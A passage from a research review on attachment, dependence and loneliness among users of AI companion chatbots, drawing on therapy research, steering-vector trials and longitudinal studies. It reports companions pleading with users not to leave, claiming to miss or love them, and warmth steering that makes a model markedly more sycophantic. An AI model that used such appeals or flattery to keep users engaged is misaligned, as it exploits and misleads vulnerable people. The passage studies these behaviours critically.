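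If the driver is hyperactivating, his therapist might take a short call from him after a near miss in January, but by March ask him to write down how he calmed himself and bring the note on Thursday. A companion that always replies at once and with the same warmth never gives its user the experience of calming himself and waiting to talk about it.

### Dependence on treatment

Therapists have long worried that clients may come to need them too much. The most useful research on this separates needing a therapist from liking one. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues surveyed 742 Dutch outpatients for *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care* (2018). They had intended to treat emotional closeness as part of dependence, but the survey items split into two groups. One group measured an ordinary, healthy bond, with statements such as "My therapist really understands me", and the other measured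 a need for contact, with statements such as "I dread ending the contact with my therapist".

The final questionnaire left out the bond and kept three scales: need for contact, submissive dependency (leaving decisions to the therapist) and lack of perceived alternatives (believing that nothing else could help). The correlations show why it matters to separate the bond from dependence.

| Correlation with | Emotional bond | Care dependency |
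|---|---|---|
| "I am dependent on my treatment" | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Bond score on the WAI | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Morale (confidence, hope, sense of control) | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Severity of symptoms | −0.20 | 0.21 |

Patients with a closer bond had somewhat milder symptoms and better morale, while more dependent patients had somewhat worse symptoms and lower morale. Yet bond and dependency were fairly strongly correlated (0.53), so a researcher who measured "attachment" loosely would combine two things with opposite relationships to symptoms and morale. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether dependence made patients worse or whether patients who were already worse off needed more help.

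Of the three scales, lack of perceived alternatives was most closely related to patients' own view that they were dependent (0.60). Geurtzen and colleagues suggest an explanation based on research on couples, which found that people who have a partner come to think less of other possible partners. A patient might similarly come to undervalue advice from friends. Their data provide little evidence for this, because patients who saw fewer alternatives reported only slightly less support from friends and family (−0.12).

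Some dependence early in therapy is normal and may be necessary. A client who doesn't yet trust his own judgement has to rely on someone else's, and one who depends on his therapist may be more willing to try what she suggests. The psychiatrists Michael Berk and Gordon Parker, whom Geurtzen and colleagues cite, think that therapy needs some dependence to work, but that this dependence can grow and undermine a patient's sense of mastery.

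Dependence should therefore fall in successful treatment, and in the best available study it did. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* (Glanert, Sürig and colleagues, 2021) followed 100 patients through an eight-week German day programme for depression. Patients' lack of perceived alternatives, meaning their belief that they had no other way to cope, fell by 0.70 standard deviations, while their need for contact with their therapist fell by only 0.33. They seem to have kept much of the attachment while losing much of the dependence.

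Patients who saw fewer alternatives also had slightly more depressive symptoms. Each extra point on the seven-point dependency scale was associated with 0.44 more points on a 27-point symptom scale. An inpatient study, *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*, also found worse outcomes among patients who reported dependence on their therapist. Many of them had personality disorders, which could explain both the dependence and the worse outcomes.

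It is less clear that therapists cause the fall by adjusting their distance. The German programme offered two therapies, one in which therapists worked closely with the relationship and disclosed their own emotional reactions, and one in which they kept the relationship more distant. Glanert and colleagues found no significant difference in dependence between the two. Dependence may fade as people recover, or because they know the programme will end in week eight, whereas most users of AI companions have no set end date.

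### Measuring attachment to an AI

The early scales of attachment to AI drew on research on human relationships. One distinguished between anxious and avoidant attachment, and another measured the four functions described above. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) began instead by interviewing 52 Chinese adults who had an emotional relationship with an AI, 35 of whom described it as romantic. They then tested a questionnaire on 673 users and identified four dimensions: emotional realism (the AI's care feels genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

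Of the 52 interviewees, 33 described negative feelings about the AI being unavailable or losing its memory. Some of these answers were hypothetical, since the interviewers asked how it would feel if the AI forgot everything. None of the questionnaire's four dimensions is a secure base, so it can measure how strongly someone has bonded with an AI but not whether the bond helps them live more independently.

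Other scales have similar names but measure different things. The AI Attachment Scale in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) covers emotional closeness, turning to AI for company, and treating AI respectfully. A polite person could score highly on the last part without feeling attached. The same paper uses a separate scale for dependence, which covers preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used a shortened Adult Attachment Scale, which measures how comfortable someone generally is with closeness to other people rather than their bond with a chatbot.

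### Companions as unusually strong attachment figures

De Freitas argues that people's relationships with AI companions show all four markers of attachment. The 14 Replika users interviewed for one study talked to their companion daily, and some kept the app open while they worked. Users also turn to companions for comfort, and some grieve when an update changes their companion. He considers the evidence weakest for the fourth marker, the secure base. One six-week study found that students with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university, but few studies compare such effects with those of other kinds of support.

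His larger claim is that companions are "hyper attachment objects", which provoke unusually strong attachment. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, including availability, apparent empathy and lack of judgement, and finds that only companions have all seven, at least to some degree. Pets, for example, are available but can't discuss a bad day, and friends aren't always available to discuss one.

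The argument depends on the assumption that the features' effects add up, so that more of each feature produces more attachment. In surveys, Replika users rated their companion as closer than most people in their lives. This is consistent with the assumption, but the surveys covered only people who had chosen the app and stayed with it.

De Freitas points to a second system, caregiving, which makes people want to comfort someone who seems distressed. A companion that pleads with its user not to leave appeals to both systems, because the user would lose a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need them. He predicts that such appeals will work better on users who are more attached, and that feeling responsible for the AI will help explain why some users replace human contact with it, even after researchers control for attachment. If he is right, scales that measure only what users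 seek from a companion will miss part of why they keep using it.

### What predicts trouble a year later

Few researchers have followed the same users for long enough to see problems develop. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted 114 American adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment. In that experiment, people assigned to talk to an AI daily about social and emotional matters became more attached to it but did not report more dependence. A year later, the researchers detected no remaining effect of the assignment.

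People's motives at the end of the experiment were more informative. The more strongly they were motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, the more problematic their use tended to be a year later (*r* = 0.55 for all motives combined). Problematic use means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale.

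What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, and frequency accounted for 22%. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and they based their measure of problematic use on a scale that counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Some of the 77% may therefore be the same behaviour counted twice. The study also had no earlier measure of problematic use, so some participants may have had the problem from the start.

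### The steering trials

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment in two trials with 3,534 British adults, using the language model Llama-3.1-70B.

They controlled the model's warmth with a *steering vector*. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers before the model produces each word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

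*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector, *λ* (lambda) is a multiplier that sets its strength and direction, and *h*′ is the result. Kirk and colleagues found *v* using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. Relationship-seeking replies included humour, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

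Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, set at *λ* = −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was most relationship-seeking at +1. In a separate test, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose. Steering also held up better than written instructions when simulated users asked the model to change its manner. But it also made the model more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. Across a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. The trials therefore can't separate the effect of warmth from that of sycophancy.

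In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together but can separate, as in a smoker who enjoys cigarettes less each year and still craves them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model after each conversation. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the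 twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Users of relationship-seeking versions scored six points higher on average than users of relationship-avoiding ones. Distress rose in every group by about two points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

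Perceived understanding fell as distress rose. This measure combined participants' feelings that they were connected to the AI, that it understood them, and that it knew what they were thinking. The score fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good marriage, in which excitement fades while understanding grows.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Users of the warmer versions scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood on average, and the faster fall would have reduced that advantage by only about two points over the month. Most of the rise in distress also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise could reflect craving or the ordinary sadness of an ending, which therapists see in clients who are doing well.

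Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (*λ* = +0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel with robots that look almost human. The drop counts against a simple version of De Freitas's argument, that adding features always strengthens the bond. The finding is less reassuring about ordinary chatbots, because when the researchers scored 100 models, the typical 2025 release fell at about 0.28 on the same scale, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

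People who discussed personal matters scored nearly nine points higher on reliance, which covers wanting to consult the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. The warmer versions raised reliance by less than three points. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

People may say they are sad out of politeness, so Kirk and colleagues also measured what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% stayed to do it. Those who stayed had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 against 36 points). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

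People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so relationship-seeking versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes. Saying goodbye to the coldest version left 16% of people feeling worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

By the end of the month, users of warmer versions were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect.

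Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45%. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependence. This pattern was more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version of the AI than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by about one extra person in every 11. The sorting counted any rise or fall, however small, and treated the last week's sadness as wanting, so the 23% should be seen as people to watch rather than as people with a disorder.

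People felt slightly better just after talking to a warmer version, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not differ in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only a single session, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm.

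The trials are strong evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment within a month without improving health. They are weaker evidence that it causes dependence, because the warmer versions did not measurably displace other relationships. An AI partner that someone has chosen and talks to for hours may have larger effects in either direction.

### A test for dependence

The definition of dependence yields two questions about a companion user, each of which compares the person now with the same person several months ago:

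1. **Benefit.** Does the person rely on the companion as much as before, or more, although it no longer does what they valued it for?
2. **Other people.** Has the person stopped turning to people they used to turn to, because the companion is there?

A yes to either question indicates dependence. Long hours, strong affection and sadness at the thought of losing the companion don't indicate it on their own, because each is also common in attachments that do people good.

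Suppose the widow still talks to her Replika partner most evenings after six months, and says she loves him. She sleeps better than she did in the spring. In June she rehearsed with him a difficult phone call to her sister and then made it, and she has since joined a choir, which takes up her Thursdays. She would grieve if Replika closed. The answer to both questions is no. She is strongly attached, and she uses the companion partly as a secure base.

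Suppose a graduate student thinks of ChatGPT as a tool and uses it for twenty minutes a day. Whenever a friend's message seems curt, he pastes it in and asks whether the friend is annoyed. In October the answer reassured him for the whole evening, but by March the reassurance lasts ten minutes and he asks four times a day. He has stopped ringing his brother about these worries because ChatGPT is quicker. The answer to both questions is yes for him, yet he would score low on almost any scale of attachment to AI, so a screening questionnaire about love and longing would miss him even though it would flag the widow.

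The test is harder to apply when company is the only benefit. If the widow had no choir and no phone call but still enjoyed her evenings, that enjoyment would count as a benefit, and the answer to the first question would still be no. It would become yes if she enjoyed the evenings less and less but still needed them, which is the pattern Kirk and colleagues looked for. The second question can miss dependence in a housebound user with nobody to ring, because he already had no relationships for a companion to crowd out.

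### Whether attachment is itself a problem

De Freitas thinks society should not try to prevent attachment to companions, because attachment can be beneficial. He wants designers to keep the features that support secure attachment, including constant availability, validation and empathy. He wants them to remove features that make attachment insecure or exploit it, such as abrupt updates and simulated distress when a user tries to leave.

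Research on therapy clients supports his main point, since those with a close bond to their therapist tend to have slightly better morale and milder symptoms. It gives less support to his list of features to keep. According to Mallinckrodt, a client who constantly seeks reassurance needs a helper who gradually becomes less available. Constant availability and validation might therefore suit the widow but make the student worse.

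Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, object to the attachment itself. They argue that an AI companion invites people to give emotion and attention to something that cannot return them, and that this is a subtle form of dehumanisation even when some users benefit. All three used Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept journals. One chatbot often told its user that it missed them, and once said it loved them. The researchers knew how such systems work but still wondered whether there was intent behind the replies.

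Two weeks of journals by three sceptical researchers are weak evidence of how companions affect most users, but the objection that the bond isn't reciprocal would apply to the widow even if she were thriving. The comparison with therapy answers this only in part. Therapy isn't fully reciprocal either, but a good therapist does care what happens to the client. The widow's better sleep and her choir won't answer the objection for anyone who thinks that being cared for is part of what makes such a bond worth having.

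Monti and colleagues agree with De Freitas more about design than about principle. A chatbot that claims to miss its user implies a reciprocity that Monti and colleagues consider impossible, and it appeals to the caregiving impulse that De Freitas wants companies to stop exploiting.

### What OpenAI tests for

OpenAI treats some emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety problem. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that, across its work on mental and emotional distress, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reported that the new model's training discourages exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and that clinicians helped define what counts as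 unhealthy.

With the update, OpenAI introduced an evaluation called Emotional Reliance, in which another language model checks whether ChatGPT's responses break the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. A developer can run such a test before release, but it measures what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the user. The graduate student's problem is that he keeps asking, but every reply he gets might still pass because each is a reasonable answer to a question about a text message.

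OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week that indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people. The estimate is based on signs of attachment in conversations, so it may include people like the widow and leave out people like the student.

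In August 2026, the company went further for teenagers and promised a version of ChatGPT that would behave less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It found that some of the advertised protections worked and others failed, and rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

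## What companion use does to adults' loneliness and well-being

Most researchers who study whether companions leave people better or worse off measure loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants. They usually ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel left out", which comes from the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People can answer about how they feel now or in general, and a companion may affect the two differently.

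### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors measured a chatbot's immediate effect on loneliness. Paid online participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
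| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points, as much as talking to a stranger did. Loneliness also fell after YouTube, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The largest drop, among people who thought the chatbot was a person, is the least trustworthy result because the researchers kept only the 37% who believed the deception, and these people may differ from those who didn't. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 recruits because they failed a comprehension check, though the results held when these people were included.

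The same team then ran a week-long experiment with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Every day, 314 people talked to it for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after, while another 362 only rated their loneliness. On average, a conversation lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and loneliness fell somewhat after every session.

The relief did not build up over the week. Loneliness fell gradually in the chatbot group, but it fell at least as fast among people who only answered the questions. In his later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as short-term rather than lasting and attributes it mainly to feeling heard.

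### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the momentary relief in the week-long experiment. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

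Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but not after three. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to right now, so a higher score could mean either more interest in being with other people or a greater lack of company.

For *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025), Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, designed as an ideally supportive friend, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted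 another student were less lonely afterwards. Texting Sam did no better than journaling on loneliness, although it left students in a less negative mood.

Sam failed despite its warmth. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but that students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give care as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, and a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end.

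The comparison also favoured the human partners because the pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting. Most of the students were not very lonely to start with, and they lived among hundreds of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might help isolated people more, such as some of the elderly.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), giving nine combinations. According to the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version, by Fang, Liu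 and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported some differences between the conditions, so accounts that rely on it are out of date.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever version they had. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned only voice or text and let participants choose how long to talk. Some might have talked for longer because they were lonely. The trial also can't show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone was given one. The same is true of the steering trials, which found no difference in psychosocial health between warm and cold versions.

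These trials suggest that modest daily use, assigned to people who mostly weren't looking for a companion, doesn't cure loneliness or cause much of it within a month. None of them resembles the experience of someone who has chosen a companion and talks to it for two hours a night.

### How nightly relief and a worsening year can both be true

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work and starts talking to an AI companion every evening. Each conversation lowers his loneliness by six points, as in the week-long experiment, but his loneliness before each conversation rises by half a point a week.

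| | Before the conversation | After | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Week 13 | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Week 25 | 48 | 42 | 6 |

The companion makes him feel better every evening, but by week 25 he is lonelier after talking to it (42) than he was beforehand in week 1 (36). A researcher who measured his loneliness before and after one conversation would correctly find that it fell, while one who surveyed him twice a year would correctly find that it rose.

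The table doesn't show what causes the rise. If he gave up five-a-side football because the companion was easier, his evenings with it are making him lonelier. If the football club folded, he would have grown lonelier anyway, and the companion is lowering his loneliness score by six points on each bad night. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how he would have got on without the companion, so long studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret.

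### How lonely users can make a companion look harmful

Lonely people are more likely to look for an AI companion. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and his co-authors found that 19.5% of Replika's 14,440 app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. This selection can make a companion look harmful even if it has no effect.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 200 are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely adults (100 people) and a tenth of the rest (80 people) use a companion, which has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The 180 users average 46.7 and the 820 non-users average 33.7, so a survey would show users to be 13 points lonelier.

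Suppose the companion lowers every user's loneliness score by six points. The users' average falls to 40.7, which is still seven points above the non-users' average. So a survey can find that companion users are lonelier than non-users even when every user has benefited.

Restricting a survey to people who already use companions removes part of this problem. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* and built a statistical model that accounted for about half of the variation in their loneliness. How much they used a companion did not directly predict how lonely they were. The users ranged from well-adjusted people who used companions moderately to frequent users with social difficulties, so an average across all of them may not describe any one group.

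Another approach is to match users with similar non-users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this with Reddit posts, using propensity scores, which estimate how likely a person was to take up a companion, given what is known about them. It then compared how the two groups' language changed over time. Companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, including grief, but also more loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

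Matching improves on a plain survey, but it can only balance differences that show up in people's posts. If someone downloads a companion the week after a diagnosis he has told nobody about, matching can't account for the diagnosis. People may also write more openly about loneliness once they have a companion and a forum to discuss it on, which would change their language even if they were no lonelier than before.

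### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in any four-month period. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so it covers much that few people would call companionship.

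People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those whose use rose tended to feel more isolated in the survey after that. This would be a vicious circle in which people turn to chatbots because they are lonely and become lonelier by using them.

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict weaker connection later. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness, which rests on a single question about emotional isolation.

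In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by arguing that a sense of connection is part of a stable self-image, which four months of chatbot use would hardly shift, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. This is plausible, but she offered the explanation after the results were known. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. When researchers try several measures without choosing one in advance, they are more likely to find an effect on one of them by chance.

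The rise in isolation could also have an outside cause. For example, a woman whose closest friendship is slowly fading might begin confiding in a chatbot in March and feel more isolated by July because her friend has stopped calling. Her chatbot use would have come before the increase in isolation without causing it. Folk and Dunn adjusted for major events such as break-ups and moving house, but this doesn't account for a friendship that fades gradually.

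### Whether companions take the place of people

The usual explanation for long-term harm is displacement, the idea that time with a companion replaces time with other people, which does more for well-being. Whether this happens depends on what the user would otherwise have done, since a companion that replaces an evening of television takes no time away from other people.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to trace this path in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to a wide range of invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured engagement by how far chatbots had become part of users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for companionship, and how much users confided in them. In the second survey, they also asked how much time users spent with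 others in person.

More engaged users spent less time with people (a standardised coefficient of −0.17 for the first measure), and users who spent more time with people had higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an effect of about −0.02, so a user one standard deviation more engaged than average would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower because of less time with people. If displacement works as Zhang and colleagues propose, its effect on the average user is very small.

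Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that lower in-person contact accounts for roughly a quarter of the link between engagement and well-being, although they write that it mainly explains the link. After they allowed for contact, the remaining association was −0.06 for the first measure and −0.05 for the others, two to three times the part explained by contact. The remaining association was no longer statistically significant, which makes it uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero.

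The order of events is also hard to establish, even though the study lasted a year, because the engagement, contact and well-being data in this analysis all come from the second survey. The first survey had not asked about time with people. Some users may have turned to Character.AI because they had lost touch with friends. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. When the researchers simulated engagement at points between the surveys, the association weakened as the simulated date moved back towards the first survey. One would expect this pattern if low well-being and heavy use simply tend to occur together.

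Among Character.AI users, average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the study's first survey to 4.41 in the second. Some or all of this drop reflects who came back, because less happy people were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their main analyses for this as far as possible, given that 63% of the sample did not return.

Companions also can't explain a general fall in human contact. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer describes recordings of more than 2,000 people's daily lives, which suggest that spoken conversation fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, a period that ended when large language model companions had barely appeared.

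*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for a day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (β = −0.099, *p* = 0.028), and social interaction rose. The difference was small, but the experiment is a better test of displacement than the survey associations above because its result can't come from lonelier people having chosen to use more AI.

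The trial makes it more credible that AI use in general displaces some human contact, but it leaves open how much of this is due to companionship, because participants gave up AI for every purpose. Someone without a chatbot might ask a colleague to explain a spreadsheet, and the two might then have lunch. In that case, the chatbot would have been displacing human contact as a work tool rather than as a companion. Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have made a point of seeing people.

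### Users who say a companion helped them

Many users say their companion has helped them. De Freitas cites a survey of students, published by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in 2024, in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

These reports deserve weight because a person who stepped back from suicide during a conversation is well placed to describe what happened. But they don't show how many lives Replika saved. There was no comparison group, and some of these students might have called a friend or waited for the urge to pass without the app. A survey of users also leaves out people who quit the app after a bad experience or who died. The Reddit study found more suicidal language among companion users, but that doesn't refute the 3%, because an app could help some people through a crisis while others get worse.

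Guingrich and Graziano give a more general reason to be cautious about reported benefits. Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness or feelings, also thought it had helped their relationships with family and friends more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. On a separate scale of social health, however, they scored no better than the others. They may have noticed improvements that the scale missed, or they may have liked Replika and assumed it was good for them.

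Evidence that companions benefit older people is promising but limited. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. This result could reflect selection, because people who are well enough to use a speaker often may be improving for other reasons. In a 12-week study of 50 people with chronic pain, all over 60 and living alone, the group that followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant was also less lonely.

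The case for a companion is strongest for isolated people over 70, but randomised trials in older adults have not yet shown whether companions help or harm them. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total. The pooled estimate is a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, which would be a substantial benefit, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, and results varied widely between the trials.

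### Whether a purpose outside the conversation helps

If the working alliance is a good model for companions, people should benefit more from a bond that serves a goal outside the conversation, like the driver's bond with his therapist, than from a bond kept for its own sake. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people the same companion with and without such a goal, but several studies offer indirect evidence.

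The clearest support comes from an experiment by Dunn and two colleagues, which the Association for Psychological Science describes. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI was useful because it served a purpose in the user's life, as the prediction requires. But the experiment compared two uses of a chatbot rather than two kinds of bond, and a person can rehearse with an AI without being attached to it.

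Comparing trials supports the same conclusion. In the six-week study of a wellness companion that De Freitas reviews, students who had the app became less lonely and reported better well-being than students without it. Li's students gained no such benefit from Sam, which was meant to be a friend, and neither did Guingrich and Graziano's participants from Replika. But the control group in the wellness study was given nothing, while those in the other two studies had a daily activity. If the wellness study's control group had also been given one, such as a journal or a crossword, they might have done as well as the students with the app.

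*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, rates the evidence that structured therapeutic chatbots reduce symptoms as stronger than the evidence that companions relieve loneliness. This is partly because researchers have run more randomised trials of therapeutic chatbots, and it doesn't mean that their effect is larger. The outcomes also differ, and symptoms can ease when loneliness doesn't, as happened among Clare's remaining users.

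The prediction for bonds without an outside goal is that closeness alone does little to reduce loneliness. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more care and belonging from the relationship, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. This fits the prediction, but the survey measured people only once, so it can't rule out that very lonely people formed the closest bonds and became somewhat less lonely as a result.

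Sahandi and Banks also found that practical and companionable motives tended to go together. The users closest to their AI had other uses for it too. Sorting real users into those with a purpose and those with only a bond may therefore be harder than the prediction implies.

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from the students in Li's experiment who were paired with each other. They had no treatment plan and no shared goal beyond sending each other a meaningful message every day, yet they were the only group whose loneliness fell. If a bond needed an outside purpose to relieve loneliness, texting a stranger should have failed to help, as texting Sam did.

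The alliance model therefore seems to fit some outcomes better than others. Having a goal outside the conversation probably helps people achieve it, whether that is driving to work or speaking to a sister. Loneliness may depend more on whether another person is involved, and a companion can help with that mainly by helping its user contact someone. The widow who rehearsed her phone call with her companion and then made the call was using it this way, but no trial has yet followed people like her to see whether they are less lonely a year later.

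## Ruptures in conversation and how they are repaired

The driver said the motorway sounded fine and then cancelled his next session. Therapists would call this a rupture, even though he never raised his voice. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) uses the word for anything from a serious falling-out to a minor tension that client and therapist barely notice.

A rupture can start in any part of the alliance. The driver and his therapist may disagree about the goal if he wants quick relief from panic and she wants him to understand it. They may disagree about the task if he wants to talk through the crash and she wants to plan routes. Or he may feel that she talks down to him, which strains the bond. One problem easily leads to another. For example, a client whose therapist won't discuss the plan may come to feel disrespected.

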